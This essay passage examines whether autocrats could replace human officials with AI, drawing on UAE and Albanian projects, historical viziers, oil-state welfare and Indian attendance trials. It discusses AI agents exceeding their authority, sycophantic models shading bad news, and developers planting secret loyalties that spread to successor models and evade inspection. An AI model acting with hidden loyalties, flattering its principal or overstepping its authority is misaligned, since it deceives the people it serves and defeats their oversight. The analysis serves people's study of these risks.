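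The most ambitious government plan comes from the United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, within two years. He said AI would become an "executive partner" (Computer Weekly, *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*). The government showed early agents to more than 400 ministers and senior officials at a retreat (The Media Line, *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*).

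By August the project had held a workshop for more than 100 federal officials. Huda Al Hashimi, a government official, called it the start of operational work and described the approach as "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In late November the Cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform called FedAI. The goals are to train 80,000 federal employees in AI, at least halve the time that government operations take, and improve the quality and accuracy of their output by 90 per cent, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap*.

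All of these are targets, and the last means little without a starting figure. The government also plans to train 80,000 employees, which suggests that it intends to keep many of them. Mohamed Roushdy, an executive at Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that the 50 per cent target is achievable if it includes services in which AI only assists, especially simple, high-volume ones. He thought that problems of trust and accountability still limited fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

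Manish Ranjan, of the research firm IDC, told the same publication that the hard part for the Emirates is redesigning data, policies and procedures, because it already has the computing it needs. This is a reason to doubt that a decayed state could follow its example. An AI tax official can't assess a farm that appears on no register, and Congolese families who avoided the state for decades left no records for it to use. AI might help clerks sort surviving paper files, but somebody would first have to visit the farms and count the people.

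Albania's AI "minister" shows why announcements should not be taken for results. Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it a ministerial title and the task of handling public tenders, which he promised would become "100% incorruptible", according to the German broadcaster DW. A decree made Rama responsible for the virtual ministry. Two weeks later, AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* concluded that Diella was not really part of the government.

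A year after the appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency, Reida Kashta, told investigative journalists that the Diella project was still in development and that its technical specifications were barely finished. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that Diella's role in tenders remained unclear. Prosecutors had meanwhile accused managers at AKSHI, the agency that built and runs the system, of rigging contracts worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group. They put AKSHI's director under house arrest. Investigators have found no sign that anyone used Diella to rig contracts.

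Rama has since scaled back his claims. In November 2026 he announced a second system, Gjoni, and said that losing bidders could check every page of a tender by hand. According to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he acknowledged that this differed from the original idea of leaving the process to Diella's screen. According to the government's account in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support each stage of procurement while people make the decisions. At a separate ceremony, described in the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj gave the following autumn as the target for introducing AI into tenders.

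The United States has many more systems in use or development. Schneier and Sanders note that the Biden administration disclosed over 2,000 AI applications across the federal government, including tools to assess disaster damage and look for fraudulent medical bills. Such tools help staff with one part of their work. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, reportedly ran sensitive government data through AI to find spending it could cut. Three weeks into the new administration, an unnamed official who had followed the team told the *Washington Post* that the team ultimately wanted to replace "the human workforce with machines". This describes an aim and does not show that machines took over the jobs.

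There is more evidence about the results of older automated systems, and some of those results are bad. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayments from welfare recipients and left them to disprove the debts. The scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year, so someone who had worked for six months could seem to have earned money while claiming benefits. In the Netherlands, the tax authority looked for childcare benefit fraud with a risk-scoring algorithm that used dual nationality as one of its indicators. Case officers could in theory review the files, but in practice the score created a presumption of guilt.

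Both scandals came to light because Australia and the Netherlands had courts, journalists and parliaments to investigate them. In Niyazov's Turkmenistan, people who received wrongful demands would have had nobody to appeal to. Human supervision inside the office may not have helped much either. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examined six deployed systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States and a police data platform in China, and found that staff often failed to follow the rules meant to keep a person in control. The paper looked at surveillance and policing systems, so its findings may not hold for a land registry.

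### How loyal an AI official would be

Developers would have to build loyalty to a single ruler into an AI official, and they can't yet reliably make AI agents stay within their instructions. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that some of their own agents had exceeded the authority they were given. Overstepping a task is different from plotting for a rival, but a ruler who wanted officials to do only what they were told would have reason to worry about both.

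The ruler would also lose the usual means of discipline. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe Weber's ideal official as one who carries out an order as if he agreed with it. They argue that this works because people respond to penalties and rewards. A human official wants promotion and fears prison, but threatening an AI official with prison would be pointless. The ruler would therefore have to find out whether it would obey him before he installed it.

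Forethought calls the main danger secret loyalty, in which a system appears to serve the state but works for someone else, as a spy does. In April 2025 Davidson and his colleagues thought that the deception developers could then train into AI was basic and easy to discover. They expected more advanced systems to hide it better, particularly if the people who built a system understood it far better than the people who inspected it. A ruler in a poor country would struggle to inspect a system because he might have no one who understood it.

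If ability helps a system to hide its loyalties, the ruler again faces a trade-off between ability and loyalty. Suppose an advanced model yields 150 and betrays him with a probability of 0.05, while a simpler one yields 100 and does so with a probability of 0.01. They are worth 142.5 − 0.05L and 99 − 0.01L to him, so he prefers the simpler one if L, the harm to him of losing power, exceeds about 1,090. That threshold is much higher than the 390 for human officials, and even the simpler model is as productive as the able human official. AI could then reduce the damage from the trade-off without ending it.

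Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might succeed with only 10 per cent of an army's AI systems on his side if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Their designers might see inaction as a sensible precaution, but in this case it would let the plotter win. Human soldiers behave similarly, according to Davidson's summary of work by the scholar Naunihal Singh. They tend to join whichever side they expect to win, so a plotter who seizes the radio station can change the outcome by claiming that he has already won.

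AI officials whose loyalty stayed fixed would not change sides on hearing such a broadcast, which would protect the ruler from a common form of coup. But he would then have to protect the means of telling the systems whom to obey. If they obey whoever holds the president's credentials, anyone who steals the credentials can command them. If they obey only one man, they may become useless when he dies, so his family would have a strong reason to prepare an alternative in advance.

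### Power without betrayal

Weber noticed that an official can take over much of a ruler's power without betraying him. Niu develops the point from Chinese history, distinguishing the formal right to decide from the practical ability to govern. Whoever chooses the information that reaches a ruler and drafts his decisions gains that ability, even if the ruler keeps the formal right. Niu's three examples each show a different way an official can gain it.

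Zhao Gao, chancellor under the second Qin emperor, brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials, and some agreed that it was a horse. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. After that, officials had little reason to tell the emperor a truth that the chancellor denied.

After the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century, the Tang emperors had palace eunuchs carry military orders to get them there quickly. The eunuchs came to decide which reports reached the emperor first. This let them influence his decisions without forging anything, for example by holding back news of a famine until he had approved a campaign.

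The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep all power for himself. This left him and his successors with far more paperwork than one man could read. Secretaries began to attach a proposed reply to each document, which the emperor could approve or replace with his own. Approving a draft was quicker and easier than writing a new one, so the drafts usually became his decisions.

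Niu finds a counterpart for each in current AI. Developers train many models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward a model for agreeing with its user. Systems that search a government's files show the person asking only the highest-ranked documents. A model can write a fluent draft in seconds, but checking it against the original records may take an afternoon. All of this can move decisions away from the person who signs them, even if no AI system is designed or trained to seek power.

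For a ruler like Niyazov, the most familiar problem would be agreeable answers. Unlike the governors who lied to him about the wheat harvest, an AI official would have no post to lose, so it might report the true figure. But if its developers had trained it to please its user, it might still make a failed harvest sound better than it was, and he would have dismissed the people who could have corrected it.

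The historical comparison has limits. Zhao Gao wanted the throne, and the eunuchs had private interests, but a search tool may rank reports badly without serving anyone's interests. Unlike the Tang emperors, a modern ruler can also have a second system, from a different developer, read every report that the first one left out. This costs money and requires someone to notice when their results differ, but it is much easier than reading the queue himself. He may also not care who decides most cases, as long as he controls the few that affect his money and safety.

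Niu's statistical evidence for the argument is weak. In ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024, a rise of 0.1 in a United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that a public database recorded any AI failure in that country the following year. The estimate uses 80 observations and falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Another version of the test meets the standard but uses only six countries. Niu calls the test a plausibility probe and grants that fewer recorded failures may mean that fewer occurred. None of the ten countries was a dictatorship, so the test does not show what would happen under one-person rule.

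### The new viziers

A ruler who replaced his human ministers with AI officials would still depend on the people who build, host and supply the AI. These people could threaten him in different ways, and he could not easily replace all of them.

Model developers are the most obvious candidates for the vizier's role, because they decide how a system behaves before the ruler receives it. Forethought thinks secret loyalties are most likely to come from the head of a leading AI company. They could tell the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors. The loyalty might exist years before a government bought the product, so testing it at purchase would come late.

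Foreign AI developers, like the Moroccan guards Obiang hired because they belonged to no local clan, are unlikely to want to replace him. They could still use their position to demand money or concessions, and their own government could order them to stop serving him. Schmitz and Bryson warn that an AI system a government depends on can become a tool of blackmail or ransom. Mobutu could not have jailed a company's managers in California the way he jailed a vizier who tried to blackmail him. A supplier might also go bankrupt or lose interest in the product.

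In a large country, the ruler can instead influence the developers. Schneier and Sanders note that AI companies are vulnerable to pressure from political leaders and have an interest in pleasing them. An American or Chinese leader may be able to coerce developers in his own country. Mobutu, Niyazov and Obiang had no developers to coerce, so a ruler in their position would have to buy AI from abroad.

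Current government projects show this dependence. Diella runs on technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, ABC Color reports. The 17 partners in the Emirates' platform include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Faisal 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*). The Emirates aim to run at least 90 per cent of their agentic systems on secure government infrastructure. This would make it harder for an outside host to cut them off, but the country would still rely on other people's models and chips.

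A smaller or poorer state could do little to build its own AI model. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A ruler could instead run a model whose developer has published its files for anyone to use, and the developer could not then switch it off from abroad. The ruler would still need someone to check the files for hidden instructions. He would also need chips, which he could not make and which exporters could stop selling him.

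If every ministry runs in the same data centre, its operators can stop the whole administration at once, whereas a strike in one ministry leaves the others working. A single technical failure can also affect every ministry. A power cut at about five in the morning on 21 January 2026 caused a small disruption of this kind in Albania. AKSHI confirmed that the outage had disrupted a government platform, and businesses lost access to records of their purchase invoices. A Bulgarian news report, *Виртуалната министърка на Албания се срина* (2026), says that Diella also stopped answering the public, but it repeats this from another outlet.

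AI officials would be hardest to run where the state had already decayed furthest. Mobutu's Zaire, which could not keep its mines running, would have struggled to supply a data centre with steady electricity, cooling and spare parts. Equatorial Guinea and Turkmenistan at least have gas to fuel power stations.

The people inside the country who manage the system might be more dangerous to a ruler than any foreign supplier, because they would know which account can change its instructions and how to delete the log afterwards. The prosecutors' case against AKSHI's managers concerns ordinary bribery, but those managers also control Albania's supposedly incorruptible AI minister. Denisa Kele, who teaches computing in Tirana, says in von Rechenberg's *Korruptionsbekämpfung per KI?* that an AI minister could become a well-disguised instrument of abuse if its programmers were corrupt.

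The ruler would have to choose these technicians as he once chose his viziers. He could require a relative's signature for any change to the AI officials' instructions, as Obiang did for withdrawals from his oil account. But a change to a model is harder to understand than a bank withdrawal, so the relative might approve something he could not judge. An able technician could explain the change to him or deceive him about it. The loyalty–competence trade-off would then concern perhaps a few dozen people instead of a whole administration. The ruler could pay so few people very well, which would make them easier to keep loyal than thousands of officials, but each of them could do far more harm.

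### Work that needs hands

AI officials could replace only the part of government that consists of reading, writing and deciding. A tax inspector who examines accounts does that kind of work, but a soldier, a midwife and a road mender do not. Rulers most fear able subordinates in the army and the palace guard, where people do physical work with weapons. Forethought expects robots and drones to replace soldiers eventually. Until they can, even a ruler with a perfectly loyal finance ministry would still have to pay soldiers and decide whether to trust a good colonel.

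AI might make less skilled clinic staff more useful. With an AI adviser on a phone, one of Niyazov's untrained conscripts might recognise a dangerous fever or give a child the right dose. He would still have to learn to insert a drip, and someone would have to deliver the drugs and stop the staff from selling them. A midwife often has only minutes to act and both hands occupied, so written advice would help her less than practice.

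AI would help road repair mainly with the office work. An AI official could compare a contractor's invoices with satellite photographs and find roads that nobody had built, but it could not tell from a photograph how thick the asphalt was. An inspector would have to drill into the road to measure it, and the contractor could bribe him to report a greater thickness. AI could make this fraud harder by choosing the inspection sites at random and sending a second inspector, but the state would still need people to inspect and repair the roads.

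Robots might one day do this work too. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once production expands, though robots still need considerable technical progress to match people at every task. Turkmenistan's lowest state wage in 2005 was about 24 to 35 cents an hour for a 170-hour month. A robot would have cost roughly three to four times as much at $1 an hour, and more than fifty times as much at $18. Wages and prices have changed since then, but where pay is that low, a government that wanted more orderlies or road crews could hire people more cheaply than it could use robots.

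## Would a ruler with AI officials have reason to govern well?

A ruler who depended on 100 supporters could keep them loyal with cash, without building a road that would benefit a million people. If AI officials and armed machines did the supporters' work, he would have to keep only a few technicians loyal, and he could do that with cash too. He would build the road only if he had a reason beyond using it himself, such as the taxes it would bring in, the unrest it would prevent or concern for the people who would use it.

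### States that no longer need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence their governments both by making demands, through voting or protest, and by doing the work every government depends on. Citing the scholar Charles Tilly, the paper traces mass education and wider political rights partly to governments' need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. It suggests that this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because no government has ever been without it.

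AI could gradually end a ruler's dependence on the people. If AI systems produced most of a country's income, the government would tax AI profits instead of wages. AI police would not refuse orders. Nobody would have to plan this, because each step would save money or improve a service. Kulveit and colleagues expect the early results to look good, with less crime and petty corruption, higher tax revenue and more efficient services. But people would then have no means of insisting that good government continue.

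In *The intelligence curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do less for their people than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil earns little from building schools, and the same would be true of one funded by AI. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the stronger effect, because it could replace people in offices and armies as well as in business, and because it would not run out as oil does. Equatorial Guinea has begun to repair its tax service now that its oil is running down, but a ruler with income from AI might never need to do so.

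Their argument concerns rulers who have AI wealth, but a ruler could have AI officials without it. If Obiang bought AI officials from abroad, he would have to pay for them from oil revenue or taxes. They might also give him more reason to want his people to earn more. If his tax office can collect 5 per cent of any increase in earnings and AI inspectors could collect 20 per cent, a clinic that kept people fit for work would bring in four times as much tax. The incentive to neglect people becomes strong only when AI does most of the work in the economy and the ruler can tax or own the companies that run the AI.

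### Generous and ungenerous oil states

No country has such an economy yet, so the best available evidence comes from rentier states, which live mainly on rents. Their record is mixed. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

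Eibl and Hertog agree that an oil-rich ruler would normally prefer to share the money with a small circle. They argue that he becomes generous when an organised mass movement tries to take over the central government, because better services may win over its supporters. A separatist movement does not have this effect, because better services will not persuade people to give up wanting their own state. Oil money lets a ruler pay for both soldiers and schools, whereas a poorer ruler has to choose and often chooses soldiers.

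They tested this on countries around the world. In the 15 years after such a movement appeared, oil-rich countries had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher than oil states that faced no such threat. Access to health care and education also became more equal. The results for primary schools were mixed.

They also criticise the statistics behind the resource curse. Most studies that link oil to poor health and schooling compare countries with the same national income. Oil raises national income quickly, so these studies compare a country that was poor until it struck oil with one that grew rich over generations and built its schools along the way. The few studies that adjust only for conditions before oil was discovered find that resources improve health and schooling. This weakens the claim that rents make people worse off, but a ruler can still waste most of the money. Child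 deaths fell by 59 per cent in Equatorial Guinea, compared with 94 per cent in Oman.

If oil rulers are generous because they fear a mass movement, AI could remove their reason to be generous. Sania and colleagues note that AI greatly reduces the labour and cost of watching a population, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it early. Drago and Laine therefore doubt that threats of revolt would protect people under an autocrat with AI, who could go back to repression once he felt safe. Eibl and Hertog, writing about oil states, expect welfare programmes to last, partly because withdrawing them gives opponents a cause to rally around. These views are compatible, because a programme can outlast the threat that created it as long as the ruler believes that people could threaten him again.

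### What a clinic is worth to the ruler

If a clinic programme is worth 5,000 to the public, and the ruler gives the public's welfare one-hundredth of the weight he gives his own, the programme is worth 50 to him. He will fund it if it costs 40 but not if it costs 1,000. Able and loyal officials affect his decision only if they make the programme cheaper.

The ruler may have other reasons to fund the clinics. If healthier people earn 3,000 more and he collects a fifth of it, he gains 600. If the clinics also make him one percentage point less likely to lose power, and losing power would cost him 60,000, that is worth another 600 to him.

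| What the programme brings the ruler | He needs taxes and fears revolt | He lives on AI income and fears revolt | He lives on AI income and fears no revolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| His concern for the public | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Extra taxes | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower risk of losing power | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| **The most he would pay** | **1,250** | **650** | **50** |

If the clinics cost 1,000, only the ruler who needs taxes and fears revolt funds them. If AI officials cut the cost to 400, the ruler who lives on AI income but fears revolt, roughly the position of an oil ruler like Qaboos, also funds them. The ruler who fears nobody funds them only if the cost falls below 50, a cut of more than 95 per cent.

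AI could plausibly make advice so cheap that even an indifferent ruler would provide it. Once a medical adviser works on a phone, each extra patient costs very little. But if half of the clinic programme's cost of 1,000 goes on midwives, medicines and buildings, AI that did all the office work for free would still leave a bill of 500. Kulveit and colleagues warn that necessities could even become more expensive, because AI systems would compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. A ruler who did not need his people might therefore give them free medical advice but no midwives.

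Rulers also spend money to be admired. Berdimuhamedow's expensive hospitals in Ashgabat show the weakness of this motive, since a building can impress visitors even if the staff can't use the equipment. Prestige does more good when outsiders measure results, as they did when they certified Turkmenistan free of polio. AI can also bring prestige without improving services. Albania's AI minister, Diella, attracted foreign press coverage long before it had a clear role in public tenders.

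Rivalry with other states has often pushed rulers to build schools and clinics, because they needed healthy recruits and literate workers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, rivalry will also push governments to hand defence, economic planning and regulation to AI. If wars come to depend on drones and chips, and people's work no longer makes the country stronger, a threatened ruler will gain more from a power station than from a school, and rivalry will stop helping the public.

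When taxes, fear and rivalry no longer give a ruler reason to govern well, whether he does depends on his character. One who gave the public's welfare a tenth of the weight of his own would value the clinics at 500, and would fund them at a cost of 400 for that reason alone. AI officials would help such a ruler do more good with the money he spends, but they would not help the subjects of a ruler who did not care about them.

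### Attendance records that nobody used

A ruler who does want clinics has to get the staff to turn up, and AI supervisors might help with that. Two trials in India tested a simpler form of machine supervision, without AI. Although India is a democracy, both trials show what happens when superiors receive accurate records but have little wish to act on them.

In 2003 a survey in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan, found village health posts closed 56 per cent of the time, usually because the nurse was absent. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an attempt to change this in 2006. Seva Mandir, a local charity, installed tamper-proof time-stamping machines at randomly chosen posts, and on monitored days the nurse had to stamp a register three times. The government announced that it would cut the pay of nurses who missed more than half of these days,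 and suspend those who did so for a second month. Field officers made unannounced visits to check who was there.

At posts with a single nurse, the nurse was present on 59 per cent of monitored days in the first six months, compared with 30 per cent at similar posts without the scheme. Over the next eight months, attendance was 43 per cent in both groups. Some nurses had discovered that a broken machine recorded nothing, and several machines appeared to have been smashed deliberately. Nurses also claimed more "exempt days" for surveys and vaccination work in the villages, which nobody could check. Their supervisors accepted the claims, so very few nurses lost pay in the later months.

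The district's chief medical officer received graphs showing the rise in exempt days, so he had the information. Banerjee and colleagues explain that he and his staff had to deal with the nurses' complaints but faced little pressure from patients. It was easier for them to keep the scheme on paper than to ask for it to be abolished. Patients had largely given up on the posts, and the number seeking treatment did not rise even while the nurses' attendance was high.

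The state government of Karnataka designed the second, larger trial. *The devil is in the details* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2017) covers 322 rural health centres, 140 of which were chosen at random to receive devices that read each worker's thumbprint at the start and end of the day. A central office was to collect the data by mobile phone and deduct leave for unexplained absences. Staff presence rose by 14.7 per cent. The gain came from nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians, whose presence rose by 18 per cent. Doctors, whom the first survey had found at work only 36 per cent of the time, did not come more often.

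The government never properly enforced the deductions. The sub-district health officials who supervised the doctors expected them to attend only about half the time and approved most of their requests for exemption. When Dhaliwal and Hanna asked these supervisors to rank their health centres, the rankings were unrelated to attendance. Officials also feared, reasonably, that doctors would leave for private practice, since monitored doctors were less satisfied with their jobs even without penalties.

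Mothers still benefited, as the share of babies weighing less than 2,500 grams at birth fell by 4.6 percentage points in the areas with the devices. But the cost of giving birth rose there, and fewer women knew about the payments the state owed them, so some staff may have made up for lost freedom by taking more from patients. J-PAL's *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring* reports that the government ended the programme because it had not improved doctors' attendance. It counts the money saved as a success, which gives little importance to the fall in low-weight births.

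Monitoring worked better in Indian schools where the employer wanted to use it. In *Incentives Work* (2012), Duflo, Hanna and Ryan tested a scheme that recorded teachers' attendance with cameras every day and tied their pay to it. Absence fell by 21 percentage points, and pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. Seva Mandir ran these schools too, but it also paid the teachers, so no one else could stop the attendance records from affecting their pay.

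An AI supervisor could bring government clinics closer to the schools' arrangement. It could compare the vaccination work a nurse claimed with the doses her post had used, and her complaints would not wear it down. It could not solve Karnataka's problem with doctors, who can still resign if they lose pay. Someone would also have to want the penalties enforced, since Udaipur's medical officer could have enforced them with the graphs he already had.

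Officials who profit from weak supervision may get rid of it altogether. China tested an AI system called Zero Trust, which compared data on officials' work and private lives for signs of corruption. Chen, in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, reported in the *South China Morning Post* that it had helped catch 8,721 officials, although it ran in only 30 counties and cities, and that officials were resisting it. Harin (2019), in *Chinese Officials Are Shutting Down AI For Corrupt Detection*, says that local officials in many areas had decided to shut it down, but Harin was retelling the newspaper's report, not confirming it independently. Officials may also have had a fair objection, since a researcher on the project, quoted by Futurism, admitted that the system was poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions.

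China's leaders later returned to the idea. *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, in The Standard, reports that Xi Jinping called for more anti-corruption tools in January 2025 and that new guidelines on using AI to detect rigged bids followed. A commentary published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes how investigators in the north-eastern city of Suihua used a language model to check old-age payments and found that some were still going to three people who had died. Support from national leaders seems to have given such systems a better chance than Zero Trust had.

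A ruler may not want honest services, however. According to the RSIS commentary, several ministers who fell in Xi's campaign faced charges of political disloyalty as well as corruption. An AI system that recorded every theft would give a ruler like Mobutu evidence against everyone who stole, and he could go on punishing only the people he distrusted.

### Orders that take full effect

The nurses in Banerjee and colleagues' study defeated a good policy by quietly not complying, and human officials sometimes defeat bad policies the same way. For example, Niyazov's officials only partly carried out his order to close the hospitals outside Ashgabat. Obedient AI officials would carry out good and bad policies alike.

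Whether the public gains depends on the ruler's orders and on which of them his officials resist. Suppose three in four of his orders are good, and that a good order does the public 10 units of good while a bad one does 30 units of harm. If his officials obey every order, the average net benefit per order is 7.5 − 7.5 = 0. If conscientious officials carry out 80 per cent of the good orders and 40 per cent of the bad ones, the average rises to 6 − 3 = 3. If corrupt officials carry out 40 per cent of the good orders and 80 per cent of the bad ones, because bad orders give them more chances to take bribes, it falls to 3 − 6 = −3.

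Even under this ruler, the public would therefore gain if obedient AI replaced the corrupt officials, but lose if it replaced the conscientious ones. The better the ruler's orders are, the less the public gains from conscientious officials' resistance. If nine orders in ten were good, full obedience and conscientious resistance would both yield an average of 6. Few rulers who decide alone and punish bad news are likely to give good orders more often than that.

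AI officials would also carry out harmful orders faster. Niyazov's decree dismissing 15,000 health workers took effect about two months after he signed it. An AI administration that ran the payroll could dismiss them the same evening. It could also close a hospital without anyone in the district helping, by stopping salaries, drug deliveries and electricity payments. Foreign protests, which slowed the hospital closures in 2005, would come after the hospitals had closed. A ruler could reverse a mistaken benefit rule just as fast, but he could not quickly bring back nurses who had emigrated or found other work.

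Developers could try to build AI officials that refuse some orders. Forethought recommends that government AI follow the law and that governments buy military systems from several suppliers, but it wrote these proposals for democracies. In a country where the president makes law by decree, an AI official that follows the law would carry out his decrees.

### Could AI warn the ruler?

A capable AI official could tell the ruler what his order would do before carrying it out. An adviser with satellite pictures could have told Niyazov about the failed wheat sowing in time to import grain. Niyazov had reason to want to know, since shortages and panic buying threatened him as well as the public. AI officials could also check whether the ruler meant a remark as an order, whereas some of Niyazov's officials treated his remarks as law.

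Warnings do less good when the harm falls on people other than the ruler. In the clinic example, the ruler might believe that the programme was worth only 1,000 to the public, and so 10 to him. If an adviser corrected the public figure to 5,000, the programme would be worth 50 to him. He would then fund the clinics if they cost 40, but not if they cost 400. Mobutu knew a good deal about what he was doing to Zaire, and more information about clinics would probably not have changed what he did.

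A better-informed ruler may neglect more people. Suppose a ruler has ten districts, one of which would overthrow him if he closed its clinics, but he does not know which. Clinics cost 1,000 per district, and losing power would cost him 60,000. Closing the clinics in a random district saves 1,000 but carries a one in ten chance of losing 60,000, an expected loss of 6,000, so he keeps them all open. If an AI adviser could identify the dangerous district, he could safely close the clinics in the other nine, which had stayed open only because he could not tell which one it was.

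The adviser would also depend on the records the ruler allowed. If the reported ban on naming tuberculosis and cholera was real, an AI system trained on Turkmen hospital files would have found no outbreak. A shrewder ruler could have doctors report the truth to him and AI officials publish a false version, which would keep him informed but leave the public ignorant.

A ruler who distrusted his own temper could tell his AI officials to wait a month before carrying out any irreversible order, and to show him a forecast of its effects in the meantime. He could cancel this rule at any time, but it might still stop some decrees that he would have forgotten within a week.

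### Whom the officials would obey after his death

Niyazov's death left his successor free to reverse many of his decrees. Forethought warns that people who seized power with AI might use it to preserve and pursue their goals "far into the future". An AI administration built to obey Niyazov alone might have kept applying his decrees after he died in 2006, with no one entitled to change them. Its designers could have made it stop when he died, but then pensions and salaries would have stopped too.

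The ruler could name an heir whom the AI officials would obey next. The heir would then have a reason to remove him early, a familiar danger for monarchs. Sultan Qaboos of Oman reduced this danger by sealing his choice in a letter, and AI officials could keep such a secret better than palace staff could, if technicians could not read it. The AI officials would still need a way to detect the ruler's death. Whoever controlled that signal, perhaps a doctor or the head of the guard, could report his death early, or conceal it and keep issuing orders in his name.

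A ruler's illness would be harder to handle with AI officials. Courtiers have often managed the affairs of a ruler who could no longer think clearly, and they could ignore his stranger instructions. AI officials loyal only to the ruler would have to carry out those instructions or decide for themselves that he was no longer fit to give them. A healthy ruler would be unlikely to give anyone, human or machine, the power to make that judgement.

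If the AI systems obeyed whoever held the presidency, rivals for the succession would fight for control of the office and its passwords. The winner would get a complete administration at once, including the tax records and surveillance files. That might shorten the fighting, and it would spare the country the loss of staff and records that often follows a change of regime. But losing would become more dangerous, because a defeated rival could no longer hide among officials who owed him favours. Each contender would therefore have more reason to strike first.
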